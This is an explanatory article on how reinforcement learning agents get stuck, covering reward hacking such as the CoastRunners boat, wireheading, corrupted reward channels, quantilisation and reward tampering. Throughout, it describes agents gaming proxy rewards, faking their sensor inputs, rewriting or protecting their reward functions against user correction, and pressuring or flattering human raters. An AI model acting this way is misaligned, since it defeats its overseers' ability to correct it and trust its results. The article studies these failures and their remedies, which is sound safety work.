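# Manipulation traps and wireheading: how reinforcement learning agents get stuck in low-value states and how exploration can avoid them

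## What does it mean for a learning agent to be trapped?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The method has produced strong players of backgammon, Go and video games, and AI developers now use it to train large language models.

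A learning agent can get stuck by settling for a behaviour that earns a little reward and never discovering that another earns more. It may also take a step that it cannot undo, or find a way to collect plenty of reward without doing the task its designers intended. In the extreme case of this last problem, which researchers call wireheading, the agent interferes with the reward signal itself. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain. An agent needs it to get out of a poor habit, but it can also lead the agent to disasters and loopholes.

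### Reward, value and exploration

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment, which is everything that responds to the agent's actions, returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on the whole history of what the agent has done and seen.

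Nothing in this loop refers to what the designers want. They choose a reward they hope will track their wishes, and sometimes it does, as when a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A cleaning robot that gets its reward from a camera looking for dirt is less safe, because it can get the same reward by covering the lens as by cleaning the floor. The observed reward, which is the number the agent receives and learns to increase, can therefore differ from the true reward, which is what the designers care about, whether or not the agent ever sees it.

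Agents do not simply grab the largest reward on offer at the next step, since that often costs them more later. They aim at value, the expected sum of future rewards. Over an endless future that sum can be infinite, so the usual remedy is to discount: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is

r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.81 r₂ + 0.729 r₃ + …

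A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. If the reward is the same number r at every step, the series adds up to r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r. Discounting also gives the agent a rough planning distance, which Leike calls the effective horizon. At 0.9, the first 22 steps carry just over 90 per cent of the total weight, and what happens after that barely affects the agent's choices. (Leike also divides by the total weight, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the division out gives rounder numbers and ranks the options in the same order.)

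The agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. At each step, it can exploit by taking the action that looks best so far, or explore by trying another in case it is better. Even a player at a row of slot machines faces this dilemma when choosing between the machine with the best record and one they have hardly tried. A common compromise is to exploit most of the time and act at random on a small fraction of steps. That works poorly when the first reward is far away. The deep Q-network, an algorithm from 2015 that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen alone, scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game, the player has to get past several obstacles to a key before receiving any reward, and, as Leike points out, random moves almost never get the agent that far.

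### Worlds that forgive mistakes

Atari games let an agent explore without lasting harm, because the game restarts whenever the agent loses. Leike contrasts this with a robot that drives off a cliff and can no longer learn from the mistake.

The technical word for a forgiving world is ergodic. Aslanides (2016), in the thesis *AIXIJS*, explains informally that an ergodic world has no traps, so the agent can always move around it without making a mistake it cannot recover from. Formally, Leike reserves "ergodic" for environments in which the agent will eventually get from any state to any other whatever policy it follows, and calls an environment "weakly communicating" if there is some policy that makes each such journey. The weaker condition is enough to make every mistake repairable in principle, and it is what people usually mean when they call a world ergodic and therefore safe to explore.

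Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes one condition or the other, because an algorithm that must visit every state many times to learn about it needs to be able to return. The assumption fails in environments with traps, and Leike observes that the algorithms of 2016 learned about bad states only by visiting them.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent for worlds with no such guarantee. It begins with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler worlds count for more. After each step, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what just happened, then rescales the weights. If an environment had ruled out the event, its weight drops to zero. AIXI then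 takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the surviving environments according to their weights. The reward here is the one the agent observes. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. Theorists study it anyway because it has unlimited computing power and gives some credence to every computable world, so if it can still get stuck, slow hardware is not the cause.

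### Four doors

A small example illustrates the different ways of getting stuck. An agent faces four closed doors and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Door A leads to a minor chore that gives a reward of 0.2 at every step. Door B leads to the task the agent was built for, which gives 0.6 at every step. Door C leads to a switch that fixes the displayed reward at 1 forever, and the agent never does useful work again. Door D leads to a pit where the reward is 0 forever. The agent can leave rooms A and B at any time, but doors C and D lock behind it.

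| Door | What is behind it | Observed reward per step | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A chore | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | The task | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | A switch that fixes the display at 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| D | A pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each return is the discounted sum of rewards for an agent that goes in and stays, which is ten times the reward per step. The observed and true returns differ only at door C.

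The first example is a greedy learner, which always picks the door with the highest estimate. It starts with an estimate of zero for every door and happens to try A. The reward of 0.2 raises its estimate for A above those for the other three doors, so it keeps picking A. This is lock-in. The agent could triple its return at any moment by switching to B, but it never tries B, so its experience never contradicts its estimates. Only its estimate for A becomes exact. Leike proves a general version of this for agents that, like AIXI, average over many possible environments. Given enough time, they learn the true value of the policy they follow, but the guarantee does not extend to actions they never take.

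An agent can also get stuck because it believes its surroundings are dangerous. In one of Aslanides's demonstrations, an AIXI-type agent starts in the corner of a grid, almost certain that the neighbouring squares are traps. It loses 1 point for each step it waits, but would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap. So it waits in the corner until the simulation ends, even though the grid contains no traps. This is the correct choice given what the agent believes, but it could only discover its mistake by entering one of the squares it is avoiding.

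An agent cannot try every door in this world, because opening C or D prevents it from trying any others. Suppose a greedy learner's initial estimate for each door is 10, the highest return possible. It tries A, gets a return below 10, and moves on to a door whose estimate is still 10. If that door is B, the estimate falls to 6 and the learner moves on again. Eventually it opens C or D, leaving at least one door unopened.

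An agent that explores at random also ends up trapped, but later. If it picks a door at random on one step in ten and otherwise chooses whichever of A and B it believes is better, it has a 5 per cent chance of entering C or D on each step. After 100 steps, the chance that it is not yet trapped is about 0.6 per cent.

The pit behind D is an irreversible trap, a state from which no sequence of actions leads back to high value. Once the agent is inside, every policy earns nothing, so being clever doesn't help. Any protection has to come before the agent enters. However, there is a proof that an agent must risk such traps if it explores enough to be sure of finding the best behaviour in every possible world.

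An agent that knows exactly what is behind each door, and so has nothing left to explore, still chooses door C, because 10 is higher than 6, 2 or 0. It has found an exploit, a way of getting high observed reward that the designers did not intend, rather than made an error or had bad luck. A more capable learner would have found it sooner. The lock on the door hardly matters, since the agent would stay even if C stood open. Leaving for the task would reduce its observed return from 10 to 6. The bound on rewards makes things worse, because with a maximum of 1, no genuine task in any environment can give more reward than a display stuck at 1. The agent behind door C even meets the most demanding of the possible meanings of "optimal policy" that Leike lists, which is a reward of 1 at every step.

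To someone who sees only the reward record, the agent at A looks mediocre, the one in the pit looks broken, and the one at the switch looks very successful. These three failures also need different remedies. More exploration helps at A, but exploration is the danger at D. At C, better information makes the agent more committed to its choice, so the designers have to change the reward or keep the agent away from the switch.

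Whether the agent should explore at all also depends on whether we count observed or true reward. Suppose it is at A and knows what the other three rooms contain but not which door leads to which. If it opens a door at random, its expected observed return is (6 + 10 + 0) / 3, or about 5.3, far better than the 2 it has now. Its expected true return is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3, which is 2. For the designers, opening a door gains nothing on average and replaces a safe chore with a two-in-three chance that the agent gets permanently stuck in a room with a true return of 0.

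### The rat and the lever

The word "wireheading" goes back, by way of science fiction, to experiments at McGill University in the early 1950s. James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher there according to *On ‘modified human agents’*, was applying weak electric currents to rats' brains when he noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. He and his colleague Peter Milner soon had an apparatus that let a rat trigger the stimulation itself. The rat worked for it energetically and persistently, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. *Dopamine and Beyond* notes that rats will choose such stimulation over food and water.

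In Larry Niven's *Known Space* stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre. In the novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969, the police find a man who has apparently starved to death while using one. AI researchers borrowed the word for an agent that obtains its reward directly and stops doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

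The analogy is good, with one qualification. Leike thought in 2016 that wireheading was mostly a future problem, because reinforcement learning algorithms usually had no access to their own workings and were not smart enough to understand them. But the rat needed only a lever within reach and a few presses to learn what the lever did, without understanding its own brain. An agent can likewise find door C by accident, although understanding the mechanism would let it search for the door deliberately.

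Aslanides demonstrates an agent that does seek out the trap. The agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the programming language can safely hold, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead. While the second tile is further away than that, it searches the maze normally. Once the tile is within range, the agent heads straight there. Every action then scores the same maximum, so the agent has no reason to prefer useful work to idling. Aslanides placed the tile there for this purpose and describes wireheading as rational for a reward maximiser almost by definition, so the outcome is expected. The timing shows that an agent can appear well behaved only because it plans a short distance ahead. The same is true in the example of the four doors. If the switch lay at the end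 of an unpaid corridor, an agent that discounts by 0.9 would walk four steps to reach it (10 × 0.9⁴ is about 6.6, more than the task's 6) but not five (about 5.9). A slightly more patient agent would walk all five.

### Four ways in

The switch behind door C is an example of what can be called a manipulation trap, a lasting state of low true value that the agent enters by corrupting its reward, its inputs, its supervisor or itself.

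The loosest fit is the flawed objective, where the agent tampers with nothing and the reward was wrong from the start. A cleaning robot rewarded for each load of dirt it picks up can score very well by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. In other cases the reward rule may be sound, but the agent interferes with the signals that feed it, by covering the camera or changing a number before it reaches the rule. If a person assigns the reward, the agent can hide its mistakes from them, or flatter or pressure them, until they enter a 1 for work that deserves less. An agent with access to its own program might also change its goals or its workings so that whatever happens counts as success.

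These categories overlap. Aslanides labels the tile in the maze "self-modification", though it modifies the sensors, and whether a sensor belongs to the agent or to its environment depends on where one draws the boundary. The standard theory uses what Leike calls the dualistic model, in which agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. That is accurate for a program playing chess, but a robot, or a program on a server, is part of the world it acts on, and that same world runs its computations. Leike judged the theory of decision-making for such agents to be still underdeveloped and kept to the dualistic model, in which no action the agent takes can change its own policy.

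## How does a flawed objective hold an agent in a low-value state?

When the reward rule itself is wrong, an agent only has to learn well to end up in a manipulation trap.

### The boat that never finished

The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course, although most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark.

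The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it knocked over each target just as it came back. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, and it never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than human players achieved, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. (Researchers have since put language models into a small grid version of the game.)

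As with door C, the boat stays because leaving would lower its score, and more exploration would not change that.

Points for targets are useful because the agent receives them long before it reaches the finish line. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat race as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal, and warns that these rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s, such as the distance covered along the track. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. With γ close to 1, a lap of the lagoon would earn a total bonus of roughly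 zero, because the boat would lose on one side of the circle what it gained on the other. Points for targets don't cancel this way, because the boat earns them again each time a target reappears.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

The points in *CoastRunners* are a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a learner can push up a proxy without any risk of pushing down the true reward. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy, and J_true(π) for its expected return under the true reward. For a given environment and set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

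J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

When a learner moves from policy π to policy π′, its proxy score rises but the designers get less of what they want. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
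|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No two cleaning plans swap places |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone has proxy 1, true 1; the bedroom and kitchen have proxy 0, true 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms beat any one room on both measures |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom have proxy 2, true 2.5; the kitchen alone has proxy 1, true 3 |

A proxy that leaves out a room or ignores the differences between rooms can be harmless or harmful. Roughly, for the proxy to be harmless, the details it omits must not together outweigh any single detail it keeps.

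The safe rows are safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can act at random, the first row fails too. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, for a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

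Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same return. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always a useful unhackable proxy.

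Nearly every proxy fails this test, so it does little to separate good proxies from bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict. It counts behaviour that no learner is likely to find, and a proxy can be hackable without leading to any hacking. The robot that gets 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms could clean the whole house and still get the top score, although the proxy gives it no reason to clean the other rooms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving test, which compares the agent with a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. With human players as the base policy, the boat in the lagoon fails this test as well.

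### Paying for the means

A proxy can be almost right and still produce the worst possible behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the mistake of rewarding a state because it leads to something good. Their example has three states, which the agent passes through in a loop:

common state → instrumental goal → terminal goal → common state

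| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

M is large and ε is small. The human wants the agent to reach the terminal goal as often as possible, and reaching the instrumental goal on the way is a small drawback.

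Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. An agent that always moves spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. A full loop takes 1/ε + 2 steps and brings in M − 1, so the average is

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2).

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, that is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy can do better. The lowest possible average is −1, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

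Now suppose the proxy gives b at the instrumental goal instead of −1 and matches the true reward everywhere else. Staying there brings in b at every step, while a full loop brings in M + b over 1/ε + 2 steps. Staying is better when

b > (M + b) / (1/ε + 2), which simplifies to b > M / (1/ε + 1).

With the same numbers, the threshold is 20/101, or about 0.2, so a proxy reward equal to 1 per cent of the reward at the terminal goal is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal forever. If b is 1, staying gives 1 per step and looping gives 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent then observes almost five times as much reward as it would by doing the intended task, and the human gets the worst outcome available.

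The trap depends on the long wait in the common state. If the wait averaged 15 steps instead of 100, a loop would yield 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, and the agent would keep moving even with b at 1.

This error has a natural source, because people tend to rate a situation by how promising it is as well as by how good it is in itself. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

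(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

A state's value here means the extra reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards. With the common state's value set at zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8, even though their true rewards are −1 and 20. A blend of reward and value traps the agent if just over 6 per cent of it is value. With M at 1,000 and an average wait of 1,000 steps, 0.2 per cent is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the trap once M is large enough and ε small enough.

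Designers can easily introduce conflation when they learn a reward function from human feedback. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function on the assumption that they choose the clip containing more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure in the corner of a grid. Two clips that stop short of the treasure contain no reward, but a person will prefer the one in which the robot is heading towards it. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method can return the value function in place of the reward function, which is conflation to degree 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this traps the agent whenever M is above about 1.01. One possible remedy is to assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where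 it ends, and to learn both.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to the key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and it climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder. The agent could stay at the top indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. A similar problem had occurred twenty years earlier with an agent riding a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving.

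These cases fit the theory, but the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. They suggest watching for environments in which the agent can rarely revisit the truly rewarding states but can linger in promising ones that bring little reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder and gets a proxy reward each time a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist earns the most proxy reward by repeating the short exercises and never completing the cure.

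### A corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, bring badly designed scores, software bugs, faulty sensors and an agent's interference with its own reward signal into one model. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It lists the states, the actions, the probability of each move between states, and the true reward Ṙ(s) in each state s. They then add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes:

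R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In most states C_s changes nothing, but in the boat race it raises the observed reward in the lagoon. If a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_s maps every true reward there to an observed reward of 1. Ordinary noise in a reward averages out over many visits, but this error doesn't, because the sensor reads 1 every time.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which here means the total true reward of the best policy for an environment minus the agent's own total. They consider the highest regret across all the environments the agent might be in.

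Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. To see where the half comes from, suppose the robot's reward reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. At least two worlds would produce these readings:

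| Activity | Observed reward | True reward in world 1 | True reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The true rewards in world 2 are 1 minus those in world 1, but a different corruption function makes the readings the same in both. The robot cannot tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in each. If it showers for 100 steps, its regret is 80 in world 1. If it bakes for 100 steps, its regret is 80 in world 2. Splitting its time evenly minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 40 in either world. The general proof pairs every environment with a counterpart constructed in the same way.

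Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, that only a few states are corrupt, and that many states have a high true reward. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the available true reward. If n states are open to corruption, its worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 when n is 100. This happens without any irreversible traps. After visiting every state, the agent uses what it learned to settle in a state whose observed reward is falsely high.

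An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a false reading against. It could check the reading if it also got information from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most q states give corrupt readings, a majority vote gives the true reward of any state that the agent can assess from more than 2q states. A single state that the designers have made safe from corruption is also enough.

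### Choosing at random among the good-looking states

An agent that has only its own reward readings can still reduce the danger by not aiming for the highest one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this idea, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the motive with a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

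In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues study, the agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays.

Suppose there are N states, at most q of them are corrupt, and at least (1 − δ)N reach the threshold. In the worst case, all the corrupt states are on the list and have a true reward of 0. The chance of picking one is then at most q / ((1 − δ)N), and every other state on the list gives at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

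δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N)).

A higher threshold raises the reward of the uncorrupted states on the list but shortens the list, so corrupt states may make up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees an expected true reward of (1 − √(q/N))² per step. With one corrupt state among 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97, the list has at least 32 states, and the guaranteed reward is about 0.94. Since no policy can get more than 1, the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. An agent that chooses the state with the highest reading may get almost nothing in the same world.

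The random choice helps because corrupt states are often the ones a maximiser would choose. If corruption struck states at random, choosing at random would have no advantage. The usual random exploration doesn't give the same protection. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with an observed reward of 0.9, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that mostly exploits and sometimes acts at random goes to the corrupt state whenever it exploits, and usually lands there when it acts at random too. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.5 chooses at random between the two states, not among the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the sound one.

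Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilisation on a small grid. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, while one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One version acted at random on a tenth of its steps. Another, softmax, chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The figures are average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

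| Agent | Observed, four goals | True, four goals | Observed, one goal | True, one goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goals, the quantilising agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning and earned around 80 times as much true reward. But results varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there permanently. With one goal and the higher threshold, the average true reward was 0.05, far below the 0.45 expected from an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile.

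The guarantee does not cover these grids, because it assumes that high rewards are common. At least half the states open to corruption must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a fifth must have 0.8 or more, and so on. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other and stay in any state it picks. Everitt and colleagues concede that this rarely holds outside toy problems. In the four-door example, the agent could not complete its first tour, since doors C and D lock behind it. The guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as corruption spreads, falling to 0.25 per step if a quarter of the states are corrupt.

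An agent that has to keep moving to earn reward must choose among policies instead of single states. Picking at random from all the high-scoring policies might not help, because in the boat race, for example, there may be thousands of ways to circle the same lagoon. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version of quantilisation that picks among policies which collect their rewards in separate sets of states. They speculate that a quantilising agent in the boat race would have to give up only about 20 per cent of its score to choose from a large range of winning policies. But the general version's guarantee is often weak, and they think the procedure needs too much data and computation to be practical.

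All these results are also for a fixed corruption function, so a given state always distorts the reward in the same way. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption.

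## Why might an agent tamper with its own reward signal or senses?

A robot can get false reward readings by accident, for example when its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. An agent that can change its own sensors can also arrange to receive whichever readings score best.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turns this possibility into a thought experiment. It splits the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that sits between that environment and the agent. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action in the inner environment and gives the box a program to run. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent sees only the result. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any way an agent might control its own inputs, such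 as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. All of them weigh up many possible environments, as AIXI does, and they differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its observations, from 0 to 1 | Yes, to fix the reward at 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to show the goal achieved |
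| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of candidate environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries the box, it expects at least p per step, even if it would get nothing in a world with no box. If it works honestly, it expects at most p r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world with no box would pay the full reward of 1. So it will use the box, at the latest, once

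p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that can earn 0.6 per step honestly, like the one behind door B, will switch by the time it is about 71 per cent sure of the box. If it can earn 0.9 honestly, it will switch by the time it is 91 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence that the box will work, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the goal takes ten steps of real work, and two fake observations would show it achieved, the box is the better choice whenever its chance of working is above 1 in 256. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes mistakes when predicting a complicated world but can predict an endless row of zeros without error.

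The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a large collection of candidate environments and tries to eliminate as many as possible. An observation eliminates a candidate only if that candidate predicted something else. The agent wrote the program in the box, so if the program replaces the real observations, the agent already knows what it will see. Once it has established that the box exists, further fake observations eliminate nothing, and it has to let the real ones through to learn more. Ring and Orseau argue this for an idealised version of the agent that already knows how its environment works when it chooses actions, and they expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way.

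This agent is not much use as a remedy because it has no task, so it would clean a floor only if doing so taught it something.

The reinforcement learning agent can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still see threats to itself. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the program either stays as it is or is replaced by a "simpleton" whose reward is always 0. If the agent sets the box to give a reward of 1, the original program gets full reward at every step until it is replaced. The agent then maximises reward by keeping its program intact, so the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive.

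An agent that aims only to survive can also fall into lock-in. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. The agent eventually stops taking that action, so it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless.

### Changing the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of tampering. In the first, an agent changes its reward function, which is usually a computer program. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In the second, an agent gives the reward function false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. The delusion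 box is an example of the second kind, and the boat in the lagoon is an example of neither.

To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. These show the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else that matters, with arrows for possible causal influence. Part of the diagram for an agent that can alter its reward function looks like this:

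A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → F₂ → R₂

A₁ is the agent's first action, S₂ is the state of the world afterwards, F₂ is the reward function at that point, and R₂ is the observed reward. The designers want the agent to increase R₂ by changing S₂, but it can also do so by changing F₂.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows in the diagram from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

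Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also has two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. A standard agent's best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

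One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. Then R₂ depends on F₁, which was in place before the agent acted, and the path from F₂ to R₂ disappears. But a longer path remains:

A₁ → F₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The reward function at step 2 determines what the agent does then, which affects the state at step 3, and the agent now judges that state by F₁. So it no longer has a reason to improve its reward function, but it does have a reason to protect it, even from the user's correction. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive too by having the agent plan as if it will always act on its present function, even if that function later changes. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent a change.

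Two other designs let the agent plan for corrections. In direct learning, the agent treats the true reward function as something it cannot alter and uses data from the user to learn what it is. In the counterfactual design, the agent works out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises reward under that function.

| Design | Remaining incentive concerning the reward function | Result on the grid |
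|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | To change it | Changes both rewards and collects everything |
| Uses its current function, allows for later changes | To preserve it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its current function, ignores later changes | None | Accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | To get more informative data about it | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds |
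| Counterfactual | To learn what it would have been | Gathers diamonds |

An agent's desire for information is usually good, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also depends on the designer's assumptions about how the user's data relates to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

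These results hold only if the arrows left out of the diagram stand for influences that don't exist. For instance, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Faking the inputs

An agent can still give an intact reward function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its view with fakes and then going to the goal area. The agent's action affects the camera, which changes the observation and therefore the reward.

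If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has a reason not to tamper with it, because the agent may need an accurate view to plan its next move. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this reason and so strengthens the incentive to tamper, even though an engineer might well expect a separate camera to make the system safer.

One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function can then withhold reward from an agent that has visited the tile with the fakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and a designer who could write such a function could program the policy directly.

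A more practical solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still keep track of where the real diamond is. For this to work, the reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. The agent must also plan as if it will keep forming beliefs the way it does now. Otherwise it may have a reason to prevent updates to its model of the world.

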